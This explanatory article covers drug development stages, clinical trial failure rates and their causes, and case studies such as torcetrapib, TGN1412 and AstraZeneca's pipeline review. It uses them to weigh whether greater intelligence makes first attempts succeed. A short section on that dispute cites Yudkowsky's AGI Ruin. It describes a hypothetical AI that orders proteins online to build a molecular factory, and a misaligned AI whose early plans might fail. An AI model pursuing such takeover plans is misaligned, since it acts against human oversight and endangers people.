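# Drug trial failure as a test of whether intelligence makes first attempts succeed

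## How is a drug tested, and why judge intelligence by drug failures?

Drug development is the work of finding a molecule that treats a disease and gathering enough evidence for a regulator to approve its sale. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug candidate is a molecule that a company has chosen to test in people after laboratory and animal work. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) put the share that win approval at 6.7%. Specialists call that share the likelihood of approval and the losses along the way attrition.

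These failures interest people outside medicine because they bear on an argument about whether a much more intelligent planner would get a difficult thing right the first time or would have to learn by trying, as everyone else does. Following one imaginary drug candidate through the whole process helps show what drugs can contribute to that argument.

### From target to approval

The FDA has already invented a suitable drug. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a fictional case study for teaching, follows a small company whose candidate, lowagliflozin, should lower blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The case study and FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to human trials, give these usual numbers and times:

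| Stage | What it asks | Who takes part | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, laboratory and animal work | Does the molecule act on the disease, and is it reasonably safe to give to a person? | Cells and animals | 3–6 years |
| Phase I | How much can people tolerate, and what does the body do with the drug? | 20–100 people, often healthy | Several months |
| Phase II | Are there first signs of benefit, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years |
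| Phase III | Does the drug help, and does it do rarer or slower harm? | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Nobody new | 8 or 12 months |

Drug development begins with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug will act on. Lowagliflozin acts on SGLT2, a kidney protein that moves glucose back into the blood, so blocking it makes the patient excrete more of the surplus glucose in the urine. According to *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, a review of computational drug design, researchers typically pick a target because genetic or biochemical evidence ties it to the disease. They then have to validate it, which means confirming that the protein takes part in the disease and that changing its activity will help patients. The benefit to patients is hard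 to confirm because, until someone has given patients a drug against the target, the evidence comes from cells, animals and comparisons between people, and researchers can only make an educated guess about whether it carries over to treatment.

Chemists next look for "hits", molecules that bind to the target. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴. That is too many to test, so companies screen a collection of real compounds or search a larger collection by computer. They then repeatedly alter the best hits so that the molecule binds to the target more tightly, has less effect on other proteins and dissolves properly. They also work on its pharmacokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug. A molecule that binds well to its target in a dish can still be useless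 because the liver destroys it within minutes.

Before the company can give lowagliflozin to a person, it must run short toxicity studies in two animal species, check the drug's effects on the brain, heart, lungs, liver and kidneys, and test in the laboratory whether it damages genes. Some animal work, such as the long studies of cancer risk, can wait until the human trials are under way. The company sends the results to the FDA with its plan for the first trial, and the agency then has 30 days to stop the trial if it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. A separate review board checks the trial's design and makes sure that volunteers know what they are agreeing to.

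In phase I, people take the drug for the first time. Researchers set the doses from animal data and adjust them while watching for side effects. Because many of the volunteers are healthy, a good result is little evidence that the drug treats anything. Cancer drugs are an exception, because the first volunteers are patients with the cancer the drug is meant to treat.

Phase II trials provide early evidence of efficacy, meaning whether a drug improves patients' disease relative to a comparison group. The company also tests different doses. The FDA warns that these trials are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial. The company mainly uses them to decide whether to run a phase III trial and how to design it.

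Before a phase III trial, the company must name a primary endpoint, the one result by which it will judge whether the drug worked. For a diabetes drug, this is the change in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous three months. The case study says the endpoint should measure something that matters to a patient, and HbA1c fits that description slightly awkwardly because it is a laboratory number that patients cannot feel. FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* calls such a measure a "surrogate endpoint", a laboratory finding or physical sign that may not directly measure how a patient feels, functions or survives, but that probably predicts benefit.

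A stand-in should be trusted only as far as its predictive validity allows, meaning how closely the result of a test or model tracks the outcome that matters, which here is benefit to patients. The same is true of mice and cell cultures. In 2008, for example, the FDA began asking makers of diabetes drugs for extra evidence that the drugs did not unacceptably raise the risk of heart disease, which a good blood-sugar reading would not rule out.

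If phase III goes well, the company files for approval and the FDA reviews everything from the animal studies to the factory. For decades the agency generally wanted two convincing trials, in case the first result was a fluke. By the usual statistical standard, a worthless drug has about a one in forty chance of looking better than its comparison in a single trial, and about a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials.

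That rule has now loosened. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one trial would be the default, according to Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). The change is smaller than it sounds, because the law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the five years before the announcement had relied on a single study. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of studies behind an approval since 2017. European regulators also accept single trials, but want the result to be "exceptionally compelling", and in September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

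Drug testing takes longer than the table suggests. The longest times for the three phases add up to less than seven years, but IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development From First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. Much of the difference comes from gaps between trials, while companies decide on the next step and prepare for it. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The FDA is trying to shorten the stage before human trials, and estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies could save 6 to 12 months by preparing only the manufacturing data that a first human trial needs. Even so, a team that picks a target today may not learn whether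 it picked well until around 2040.

### What counts as a first attempt

A first-try failure happens when a plan or product fails the first time anyone uses it on the real system it is meant for. For a drug, that system is a sick person, and tests in cells, mice and computer models are preparation. So a drug candidate's first attempt begins when it enters phase I, where people take it for the first time.

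A new drug is often not the first to act on its target. In the FDA's story, three drugs that block SGLT2 are already on the market, so lowagliflozin's makers know that blocking the protein in the kidney lowers blood sugar, and roughly what side effects to look for. Lowagliflozin should also stop the gut from absorbing glucose, which is new. If it didn't, a new idea would have failed on its first attempt, whereas success in the kidney would owe much to other companies' earlier trials. A success rate that combines close relatives of existing drugs with drugs against untried targets is therefore a poor guide to how first attempts go.

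The phases are themselves a way of learning by trying. Researchers use phase I to correct the dose and phase II to help design phase III, so an approved drug has had at least some help from earlier rounds in people. But the molecule stays the same throughout. If the molecule or its target is wrong, changing the dose won't rescue the drug, and the company has to start again with another molecule.

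### The dispute about intelligence

One side holds that a far more intelligent planner would get hard things right the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this in *AGI Ruin*, a MIRI essay on why advanced AI could kill everyone. He says that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than people need. He thinks the limit on how much can be learned from evidence is very high, although one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can at best eliminate half of the probability spread over the remaining explanations. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after a day or so of playing against itself. Another is a hypothetical AI that designs proteins, orders them from a laboratory over the internet and has somebody mix them into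 a working molecular factory, apparently without years of failed prototypes. Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about human first attempts. His central fear in the essay is that people will have to make a dangerous AI safe on the "first critical try", whereas scientists can normally retry as often as they like.

The other side holds that no planner can make up for missing knowledge. If a protein in the gut has a second function that no existing measurement bears on, no amount of thought about those measurements will reveal it. A more intelligent planner can choose a more sensible range of guesses, but it is still guessing. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough, because the planner would also need to know the state of the particular body, and because calculating a living cell's behavior exactly from its atoms would take far too much computation. People on this side can also use the Go example.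 AlphaZero learned by playing an enormous number of games, which it could do easily because a computer can simulate a Go board perfectly. Nobody has a simulator like that for a patient. If this side is right, even a superhuman AI would need experiments, and the early plans of a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) might fail for much the same reason that drugs do.

### Why drugs make a useful test

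Drug trials give concrete evidence about whether intelligence makes first attempts succeed, and better evidence than most of the cases people cite. When a war plan or a company merger goes badly, historians can argue for decades about whether the planners were foolish, unlucky or short of information, and sometimes about whether the plan failed at all. In drug development, the planners are capable people with years of training, and they have strong reasons to get it right, since a failure in phase III can waste a decade of work. Companies must also put much of what they know on file before the first human dose, and state before a pivotal trial what would count as success. A comparison group then shows what would have happened without the drug.

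The records have flaws. Kaplan found that the average study behind a new drug took longer than the one-year limit in US law to post its results publicly. Companies also abandon some candidates for business reasons, and those decisions aren't evidence of what anybody knew. More approvals now rest on a single trial, so a favourable verdict is a little more likely to be a fluke than under the older standard. Even so, the records remain unusually good by the standards of other fields.

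If reasoning is enough to make first attempts succeed, then of two teams given the same genetic studies, animal results and published trials, the one that reasons better should pick successful drugs more often. Machine learning now allows something close to this comparison. AI-discovered drugs can be compared with a baseline, the success rate of similar drugs that people developed without AI. A drug counts as AI-discovered if a machine-learning system largely chose its target, molecule or use, though nobody has agreed how large the system's part must be.

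If a lack of observations limits drug success, failure rates should fall only where researchers get new measurements, such as from a large genetic survey, a better way of examining diseased tissue, or another company's trial against the same target. Without new measurements, applying more intelligence to the old data should make little difference to how many candidates fail, however much it speeds up the chemistry.

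In practice, the effects of better reasoning and better information are hard to separate. A good reasoner also chooses good experiments, so a new measurement may itself result from intelligence, and the improvement could be credited to either. A team can also reduce its failures without being any cleverer or better informed, by making another drug like the ones that already work. And an industry that has become better at its job may move on to harder diseases, so that its failure rate stays the same. A raw failure rate is therefore weak evidence unless the drugs being compared are for similar diseases and act on targets that researchers understood about equally well beforehand.

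## How many drug candidates fail, and for what reasons?

Estimates of a drug candidate's likelihood of approval range from about 7% to 14%. The usual figure of one in ten goes back to 2014, when Hay and colleagues calculated a rate of 10.4% from 4,451 drugs in Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drugs in development. Citeline reports that later analyses of newer data from the same database found 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Its own estimate in 2024 was 6.7%.

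Two studies that counted differently found success rates about twice as high. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used a larger set of trial records and found a rate of 13.8%. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) covered only 18 large companies and found an average of 14.3%.

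| Who counted | Years of data | What they counted | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 2003–2011 | 7,372 drug-disease pairs | 10.4% |
| Biomedtracker update of 2021 | 2011–2020 | 9,704 drug-disease pairs | 7.9% |
| Citeline | 2014–2023 | 10,954 drug-disease pairs | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 41,040 drug-disease pairs | 13.8% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 2,092 drugs | 14.3% |

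### How the phases multiply

Citeline gets its 6.7% by multiplying four rates. In its data, 47.3% of candidates in phase I went on to phase II, 28.0% of those in phase II went on to phase III, and 55.0% of those in phase III led to an application for approval. Regulators then approved 91.8% of the applications.

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

Of 1,000 candidates that enter trials, 527 drop out in phase I, about 340 in phase II, 60 in phase III and 6 at regulatory review, leaving 67 that reach the market. Because the success rates of the stages multiply, the stage with the lowest rate leaves the most room to raise the overall rate. Doubling the number of candidates that pass phase II would raise it from 6.7% to 13.4%, while it would reach only 7.3% if regulators approved every application. Better knowledge of the disease would therefore help most in phase II, the first real test of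 benefit.

No single group of drugs faced all four of those rates, because a candidate in phase III in 2015 had entered phase I years earlier, when conditions were different. More than 75% of candidates passed phase I in 2006–2008, and fewer than 40% did in 2021–2023. Citeline's explanation is that companies used to treat phase I as a safety check on healthy volunteers, but now they often enroll patients, look for early signs of benefit and drop the weak candidates. Success rates in phases II and III have also fallen, though they should have risen if those early signs were good predictors. The early signs may predict little, or companies may be attempting diseases that are harder to treat.

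### Why the estimates differ

Companies often test one drug against several diseases. If a company tries a drug in five cancers and wins approval for one, the success rate is 20% counting drug-disease pairs, but 100% counting drugs. Wong and colleagues found a success rate of 13.8% across all pairs and 21.6% when they counted only each drug's lead disease, the main one its developer was pursuing. Hay and colleagues' rate rose from 10.4% to 15.3% in the same way. The lead-disease rate is probably the better measure of a company's judgment, since some of the other trials are inexpensive attempts, unlikely to succeed, to find more uses for a drug the company already has.

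Missing records matter even more. Suppose ten candidates enter phase I, six go on to phase II and three of those reach phase III. The true rates are 60% and 50%, so 30% get through both phases. If the database lacks the phase II trial of one of those three, five of ten appear to have passed phase I and two of five to have passed phase II, so only 20% appear to get through both. Wong and colleagues avoided this error by assuming that any drug seen in phase III must have passed phase II. When they multiplied phase rates in the older way, the same data gave 6.9%, almost exactly Citeline's figure. The gap between 7% and 14% may therefore be due more to how trials are counted than to differences between the drugs.

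Unfinished programs also make the success rate hard to estimate. Companies announce few of their early failures, so Wong and colleagues assumed that a program had ended if nothing followed within 360 days of phase I, 540 days of phase II or 900 days of phase III. They left programs that were still under way out of the overall count. A program can fail within a year but usually needs about ten years to succeed, so leaving out unfinished programs removes many future successes and greatly lowers the overall rate. Their three phase rates (66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%) multiply to about 23%, far above their overall rate of 13.8%. The 23% is probably too high, because filling in missing records only adds successes.

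Schuhmacher and colleagues used a simpler method, dividing the number of new drugs that the FDA approved for each company between 2006 and 2022 by the number that the company had in trials over the same years. They acknowledge that this can't correct for trials that straddle the start or end of the period. They also averaged the companies' rates, so Eisai, with 38 drugs, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Pooling all the drugs gives 274 approvals from 2,092, or 13.1%. Company rates ranged from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen, but a low rate didn't mean a poor business. AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira, which it kept extending to new diseases, brought in nearly $200 billion, though the method counts it as at most one success.

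Large companies seem to succeed more often than small ones, and Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest that small firms are less skilled at running trials and more willing to take risks. But about 65% of the new drugs that major companies got approved in 2015–2021 came from outside, mainly from biotech firms. A buyer can wait for promising results, while the drugs that nobody buys stay on the small firms' records, so some of the large companies' apparent skill probably comes from selecting drugs that already looked likely to succeed.

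A drug's chance of approval depends most on the disease it treats. Wong and colleagues found a likelihood of approval of 3.4% for cancer and 20.9% for everything else. Cancer accounted for 42% of their drug-disease pairs, so a change in the share of cancer drugs can move the industry's overall rate even if no one has become better or worse at developing drugs. In Citeline's newer data, approval rates range from 4.5% for respiratory disease and 4.7% for cancer to 19.1% for blood disorders. The definition of a disease group can also matter a great deal. Wong and colleagues found a 6.2% likelihood of approval for rare diseases, while the figure was 25.3% in an earlier Biomedtracker study that left out rare cancers.

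### Sixty years of failure

Success rates have changed little in the newest figures. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reports that phase III success rose in 2024 while success in phases I and II fell. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024, although small companies using AI did better in phase I.

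Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average success rate of 42% in 2025, up from 31% in 2024. This is compatible with a likelihood of approval below 10% because it is a rate for single trials. It also covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, which favors diseases with more successes.

Over a longer period the record is strikingly flat. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected 60 estimates of clinical failure from 25 publications and averaged them by decade:

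| Decade | Average share of candidates that failed |
|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 89.7% |
| 1970s | 80.8% |
| 1980s | 79.5% |
| 1990s | 88.1% |
| 2000s | 90.7% |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 90.8% |

I would not put much weight on the dip in the middle.

The early figures come from surveys that often covered fewer than 100 drugs, and one of those studies reported both the highest (98.2%) and lowest (68.8%) failure rates in the collection. Even so, the share of candidates that failed ended up where it had started, although chemistry, genetics and computing improved greatly between the 1960s and the 2010s. Citeline attributes this to companies picking the easy targets first and to each good drug on the market raising the standard for the next.

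### The reasons companies give

Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development and Publication of Trial Results*, took 640 new drugs that entered phase III or another decisive trial between 1998 and 2008 and followed them to the end of 2015. By then 344 of them, or 54%, had failed. The researchers searched company filings, press releases, conference abstracts and calls with investors for the reasons:

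| Reason | Drugs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of efficacy | 195 | 57% |
| Commercial or other strategic reasons | 74 | 22% |
| Safety | 59 | 17% |
| Unknown | 16 | 5% |

Regulators somewhere in the world approved the other 296 drugs, or 46% of the total. If every drug that failed on safety had been safe and won approval, the share would have risen to 55%. If every drug that failed on efficacy had worked, it would have risen to 77%.

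Other counts rank the causes in the same order. In two short surveys for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Arrowsmith (2011) attributed 51% of phase II failures with a known reason to lack of efficacy, 29% to company strategy and 19% to safety. For failures in phase III or at the regulator, the shares were 66% for efficacy and 21% for safety. *Why 90% of Clinical Drug Development Fails and How to Improve It?* (Sun et al., 2022) attributes 40–50% of failures to lack of efficacy, about 30% to toxicity, 10–15% to poor drug-like properties and about 10% to commercial reasons and poor planning. The figure for drug-like properties includes pharmacokinetic problems, which used to cause many more failures than they do now.

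These numbers depend on what companies chose to disclose. A company with mediocre results may prefer to announce a change of strategy, and outsiders can rarely check. Hwang and colleagues counted 74 drugs that failed for commercial reasons, and only 6 of them had their trial results published in a journal. Some failures counted as commercial could therefore be scientific. But others are surely commercial, especially in cancer, where several companies often work on the same target and the slower ones give up.

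The counts are also least informative about phase I, where, by Citeline's rates, more than half of all losses happen. Hwang and colleagues studied only drugs that had reached a decisive trial, so it would be a mistake to apply their 57% to every failed candidate.

Findings also differ on how much a drug's novelty matters. In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* (2006) identified a new mechanism of action as the most important predictor of failure, as one would expect if ignorance of biology were the main problem. Hwang and colleagues also analyzed novelty, but they found that approval was most strongly linked to rare-disease status, company size and whether the drug was for cancer. Perhaps novelty matters less by phase III because phase II has already removed many of the bad ideas.

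### What "lack of efficacy" can mean

A drug can fail on efficacy because it has the wrong target, because too little of it reaches the right tissue, or because the trial was flawed. None of the counts above separates these cases, which have very different implications for the dispute about intelligence.

A drug aimed at the wrong target acts on the protein as intended, but the disease continues. The protein may matter in mice but not in people, or it may be a consequence of the disease rather than a cause. This kind of failure is almost entirely due to unknown biology. The company usually had a sensible argument and favorable animal results, and *The 5% Problem*, a review of animal-to-human research, counts such a failure as a failed prediction by the animal model. A more intelligent team might have doubted the target more, but could not have been sure without evidence from people.

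A trial doesn't test the idea about a disease if too little of the drug reaches the diseased tissue. Sun and colleagues think this cause of failure is neglected. They argue that chemists work hard to make a molecule bind tightly to its target but give too little attention to how much of it ends up in diseased tissue compared with healthy tissue. A potent molecule that reaches the tumor poorly needs a high dose, which then poisons other organs. Iniparib, a cancer drug from Sanofi, failed in a related way in phase III in 2011. It was tested as a blocker of PARP, a protein that repairs DNA, but laboratory work then showed that it barely blocked PARP. Drugs that do block PARP later won approval for some breast cancers.

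Unknown biology explains only part of this. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new molecule will spread through a diseased human brain or tumor, but companies can often measure its spread with scans or tissue samples before they pay for a large trial. A company that could take these measurements but doesn't has made a planning mistake.

Flawed trials can hide the benefit of a drug that works. The company may enroll patients whose disease is too advanced, choose a measure that changes too slowly, or recruit too few people. Antidepressants are the best-known example. Even for the ones that won approval, about half of the trials that companies registered with the FDA failed to show a clear benefit. Better reasoning could prevent many such failures, although designing a good trial also takes knowledge of how the disease progresses and in which patients.

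Some trials fail by chance even though the drug works. Companies usually make a phase III trial large enough to have an 80–90% chance of detecting the benefit they expect. Suppose that 60 of 100 drugs entering phase III work, and that each of their trials has a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. Then 54 working drugs pass and 6 fail, while about 1 of the 40 ineffective drugs passes by chance. The overall pass rate is 55%, the same as Citeline's, and about one failure in eight is a drug that works. The figure of 60 is an assumption, but the example shows that even perfect knowledge of biology would not bring the recorded failure rate to zero.

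Researchers still disagree about how much of the failure is due to biology. Filipova and colleagues attributed 77% of failures to biological causes (efficacy, safety and pharmacokinetics) and took this as a reason to doubt animal testing. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments or for firms that sell alternatives. In a letter to the journal, Groenen objected that they had confused the measure on which a drug fails with the reason it fails. A drug can fail on a biological measure because its developers chose the wrong dose, patients or endpoint. Replying in *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) accept that such decisions contribute but say nobody has shown them to be the main explanation.

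Groenen's distinction is right, so the 77% does not measure unknown biology. But Groenen's list of human decisions also includes poor validation of targets and incomplete understanding of human disease, which are gaps in knowledge at least as much as errors of judgment. Unknown biology probably explains most efficacy failures, while a substantial minority, of unknown size, probably came from doses and trials that a better planner could have improved.

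### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, is a famous failure of a well-supported idea. Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. Low-density particles, or LDL, leave cholesterol in artery walls, and statins, which lower LDL, prevent heart attacks. High-density particles, or HDL, appear to carry cholesterol away, and in large population studies people with more HDL cholesterol had fewer heart attacks. Pfizer wanted to raise HDL by blocking CETP, a blood protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP was also expected to lower LDL.

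A good deal of evidence supported the plan. Around 1990, researchers described Japanese families who lacked working CETP and had very high HDL and apparently little heart disease. Rabbits developed less artery disease when scientists blocked CETP. In early human trials, torcetrapib raised HDL substantially.

Some of the evidence counted against torcetrapib. A 1996 study of Japanese-American men in Hawaii found more heart disease among carriers of a CETP mutation, despite their higher HDL. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure slightly in early trials. Pfizer judged that the benefit to cholesterol would outweigh the increase in blood pressure, and reportedly spent about $800 million on the drug.

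The decisive trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, Pfizer's statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, as its designers intended. But 93 patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, and those on torcetrapib had 25% more major cardiovascular events. Pfizer stopped the trial on December 2, 2006, two days after its chief executive praised the drug to investors as one of the most important of its generation.

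Researchers then had to work out whether the molecule or the target was to blame. Patients on torcetrapib had higher blood pressure, less potassium in the blood and more aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands that makes the body hold on to salt. Laboratory studies showed that torcetrapib made adrenal cells release aldosterone even without CETP, and that other CETP blockers did not have this effect. This side effect probably explains part of the harm, but it may not explain all of it, because some of the extra deaths were from cancer and infection.

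That left hope for the target, and three other companies tested it with cleaner molecules:

| Drug and company | Patients | Effect on HDL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib, Roche | 15,871 | Up by about a third | No benefit; stopped in 2012 |
| Evacetrapib, Eli Lilly | 12,092 | More than doubled | No benefit; stopped in 2015 |
| Anacetrapib, Merck | 30,449 | About doubled | 9% fewer major coronary events; Merck did not seek approval |

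Anacetrapib's small benefit was about what one would expect from its effect on LDL and similar particles, without any contribution from HDL. In 2012, Voight and colleagues had also found that people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL had no fewer heart attacks than other people. These results suggest that high HDL is associated with a healthy heart but does little to cause it.

Torcetrapib therefore failed for two separate reasons, an unexpected effect of the molecule and a mistaken belief about HDL. A much better reasoner could have noticed that a correlation between HDL and heart disease does not show that raising HDL helps, and could have given more weight to the Hawaiian study and the rise in blood pressure. That might have been enough for it to advise against such a large investment. It might also have thought of testing the drug on adrenal cells, which would have been cheap.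 But nothing known in 2006 settled whether raising HDL would prevent heart attacks, and finding out took genetic studies and trials in tens of thousands more people.

### TGN1412

Safety failures can come from missing knowledge too. The German company TeGenero hoped to treat leukemia and autoimmune disease with TGN1412, an antibody that activates certain immune cells through CD28, a protein on their surface. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received a dose 500 times smaller, relative to body weight, than one monkeys had tolerated well. Within hours, all six had a violent immune reaction and their organs began to fail. All survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

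Scientists later found that the monkeys were unsuitable for testing the drug, because the type of immune cell that probably caused the reaction carries CD28 in people but not in the monkeys. Animal tests miss many toxic effects even in ordinary cases. In one industry analysis that Filipova and colleagues cite, animals had shown 48% of the toxic effects that later appeared in people, though when animals showed no toxic effects, people also showed none 86% of the time.

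Ignorance of that difference explains why the first man fell ill, but not why the other five did. The trial staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, too quickly to see how one reacted before treating the next. A planner who knew no more about CD28 but took seriously the chance of being wrong would have waited longer between doses. European regulators have since advised companies to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. Researchers in Russia later tested the same antibody, starting at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers tolerated it.

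## What has reduced drug failure in the past?

Drug companies have sometimes reduced their failures. They could have done so by making new measurements, by reasoning better about old evidence, or by running tests they had been skipping and stopping drugs they had been letting through. An ideal planner would be disciplined enough to do the last of these, but ordinary people with better incentives might be too.

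### Pharmacokinetics

Poor pharmacokinetics caused about 40% of drug failures in 1991 and about 10% in 2000, according to Shih (2018). No other major cause of failure has shrunk so much.

Before the 1990s, companies learned how the body handles a molecule mainly by giving it to animals. This was slow and expensive, so they put it off until only a few molecules remained. Animals also absorb and break down many drugs differently from people. Laboratories then developed small, automated tests using human enzymes and cells, and by the late 1990s companies routinely ran them while chemists could still change the molecule.

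*ADDME* (Tsaioun, Bottlaender and Mabondzo, 2009) describes the main tests, which roughly follow a pill through the body. The drug has to dissolve, so chemists measure its solubility in suitable fluids. To predict absorption, they measure how much of the drug crosses a sheet of Caco-2 cells, which come from a human colon tumor but behave somewhat like the lining of the gut. To estimate how long the drug will last, they mix it with liver microsomes, fragments of liver cells containing enzymes that break down drugs, and measure how fast it disappears. They also measure how much of the drug binds to proteins in the blood, since only the unbound drug can reach its target.

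Another test shows whether the molecule blocks the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down many medicines in the liver. For example, some patients took the allergy drug terfenadine with the antifungal ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin, both of which block the enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. Terfenadine built up in their blood and impaired their heart function. Its withdrawal from the market cost an estimated $6 billion. Tsaioun and colleagues think that modern tests would have caught the problem early. Tsaioun worked for a company that sells such tests, but the claim is plausible because a laboratory can now measure the enzyme's role and the drug's effect on the heart's electrical channels without giving anyone the drug.

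A bad result seldom ends a project. If microsomes destroy a molecule in minutes, chemists can work out which part the enzymes attack, change that part and test again. So the improvement came from making many more attempts in dishes, where each one was cheap, rather than from getting molecules right at the first attempt.

Scientists could also check whether tests in a dish predicted what happens in the body. *Insights in drug metabolism and transport* (Piñeiro-Llanes, Stec and Cristofoletti, 2023) explains that they can use rat microsomes to estimate how fast a rat's liver will clear a drug, then compare the estimate with what happens in living rats. If the two agree, scientists have some reason to trust an estimate for people from human microsomes. The same editorial reports that pharmacokinetics accounted for less than 1% of 148 failures in 2011 and 2012 between phase II and the application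 for approval. That count leaves out phase I, where many such problems would show up, so it probably exaggerates the improvement.

Reasoning also helped. The chemist Christopher Lipinski proposed the Rule of 5, a set of simple limits for drugs that people can swallow. The molecule should weigh less than about 500 hydrogen atoms, should not be too greasy, and should have no more than five hydrogen-bond donors and ten acceptors, which are the parts that bond with water. Chemists can apply the rule before making a molecule. But such rules depend on measurements of earlier molecules, as do the computer models that Shih also credits, and some successful drugs break the rules.

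Fixing pharmacokinetics did surprisingly little to reduce the overall failure rate. If 90 of 100 candidates fail and pharmacokinetics causes 40% of the failures, it eliminates 36 candidates. If it causes only 10%, it eliminates 9. The other 27 should have had a chance to succeed, yet the averages that Filipova and colleagues collected show slightly more failure in the 2000s than in the 1990s. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of drugs, but most of those 27 must have failed for some other reason, probably lack of efficacy. Shih found that failures from lack of efficacy had not become much less common.

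### AstraZeneca's five questions

AstraZeneca, a large British-Swedish drug company, had a poor record in the late 2000s. It was bringing more drugs into late-stage trials than the industry average, but more of them were failing there, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). The company reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and published the result as *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). The review set out five things that a project had to get right:

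| Question | What the team should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | The target plays a part in the human disease, and changing its activity should help |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the diseased tissue and acts on the target there |
| Right safety | The helpful dose is well below the harmful one |
| Right patients | The team knows which patients are likely to respond and can find them |
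| Right commercial potential | The drug would improve on existing treatments enough for someone to pay for it |

Most drug developers would have agreed with all five points in 2005, so none of this was a scientific discovery. But AstraZeneca now required teams to address the points with data before it spent more money. It also wanted a culture in which teams looked for the truth about their own projects. Scientists who are rewarded for moving molecules forward have a reason to avoid any test that might stop one.

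If a company doesn't measure whether a drug reaches its target tissue, it may not be able to tell why a trial failed. *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues, 2012) examined phase II decisions on 44 programs at Pfizer. Most of the failures were due to lack of efficacy, but in 43% of cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had tested the mechanism adequately. For example, too little of the drug might have reached the target.

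AstraZeneca also moved some safety tests earlier. Roberts (2013) reports that the company had been halting more than 20% of its potential medicines during the formal animal safety studies. It planned to give animals repeated doses for two weeks, and to check the heart and circulation thoroughly, before those studies began. It hoped to halve the number of drugs that failed in them.

AstraZeneca's success rate from the choice of a candidate drug to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to the newsletter Deep Phenotype in *Sources & Evidence*. This rate starts before human trials, so it isn't a likelihood of approval. By AstraZeneca's account, its projects now rarely failed on safety or because the drug hadn't acted on its target. The main remaining cause of failure was that the scientific idea was wrong.

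How much of the rise came from the five questions is hard to tell:

- AstraZeneca compared itself with its own past, and its past was unusually bad. A company that has had a run of bad luck will usually do better afterward whatever it changes.
- It ran fewer projects. If it dropped the weakest ideas before they became candidates, its success rate would rise even if it produced no more medicines.
- It changed the diseases it worked on, and in 2012 it closed most of its own brain research. Tsaioun and colleagues put the share of brain drugs that reach the market at 3–5%, against 9% for drugs in general.
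- Few drugs chosen in 2012 could have finished phase III by 2016, so many of the late successes must have come from drugs that AstraZeneca had picked before the framework existed. Better decisions about doses and patients could have helped those drugs, but better choices of target could not.

BioCentury adds that the figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a more telling test.

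Even so, a fivefold rise is large, and the causes of failure shifted as one would expect if the framework worked. Some of the improvement was probably real, and most of that came from discipline. This gives some support to the view that better planners would fail less, because AstraZeneca had been making avoidable mistakes. It also suggests a limit to what better planning can do, because about four in five candidates still failed after many of those mistakes were gone. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca* reports that lack of efficacy remained a root cause. AstraZeneca responded by building a program to find better targets.

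### Inherited variants as natural experiments

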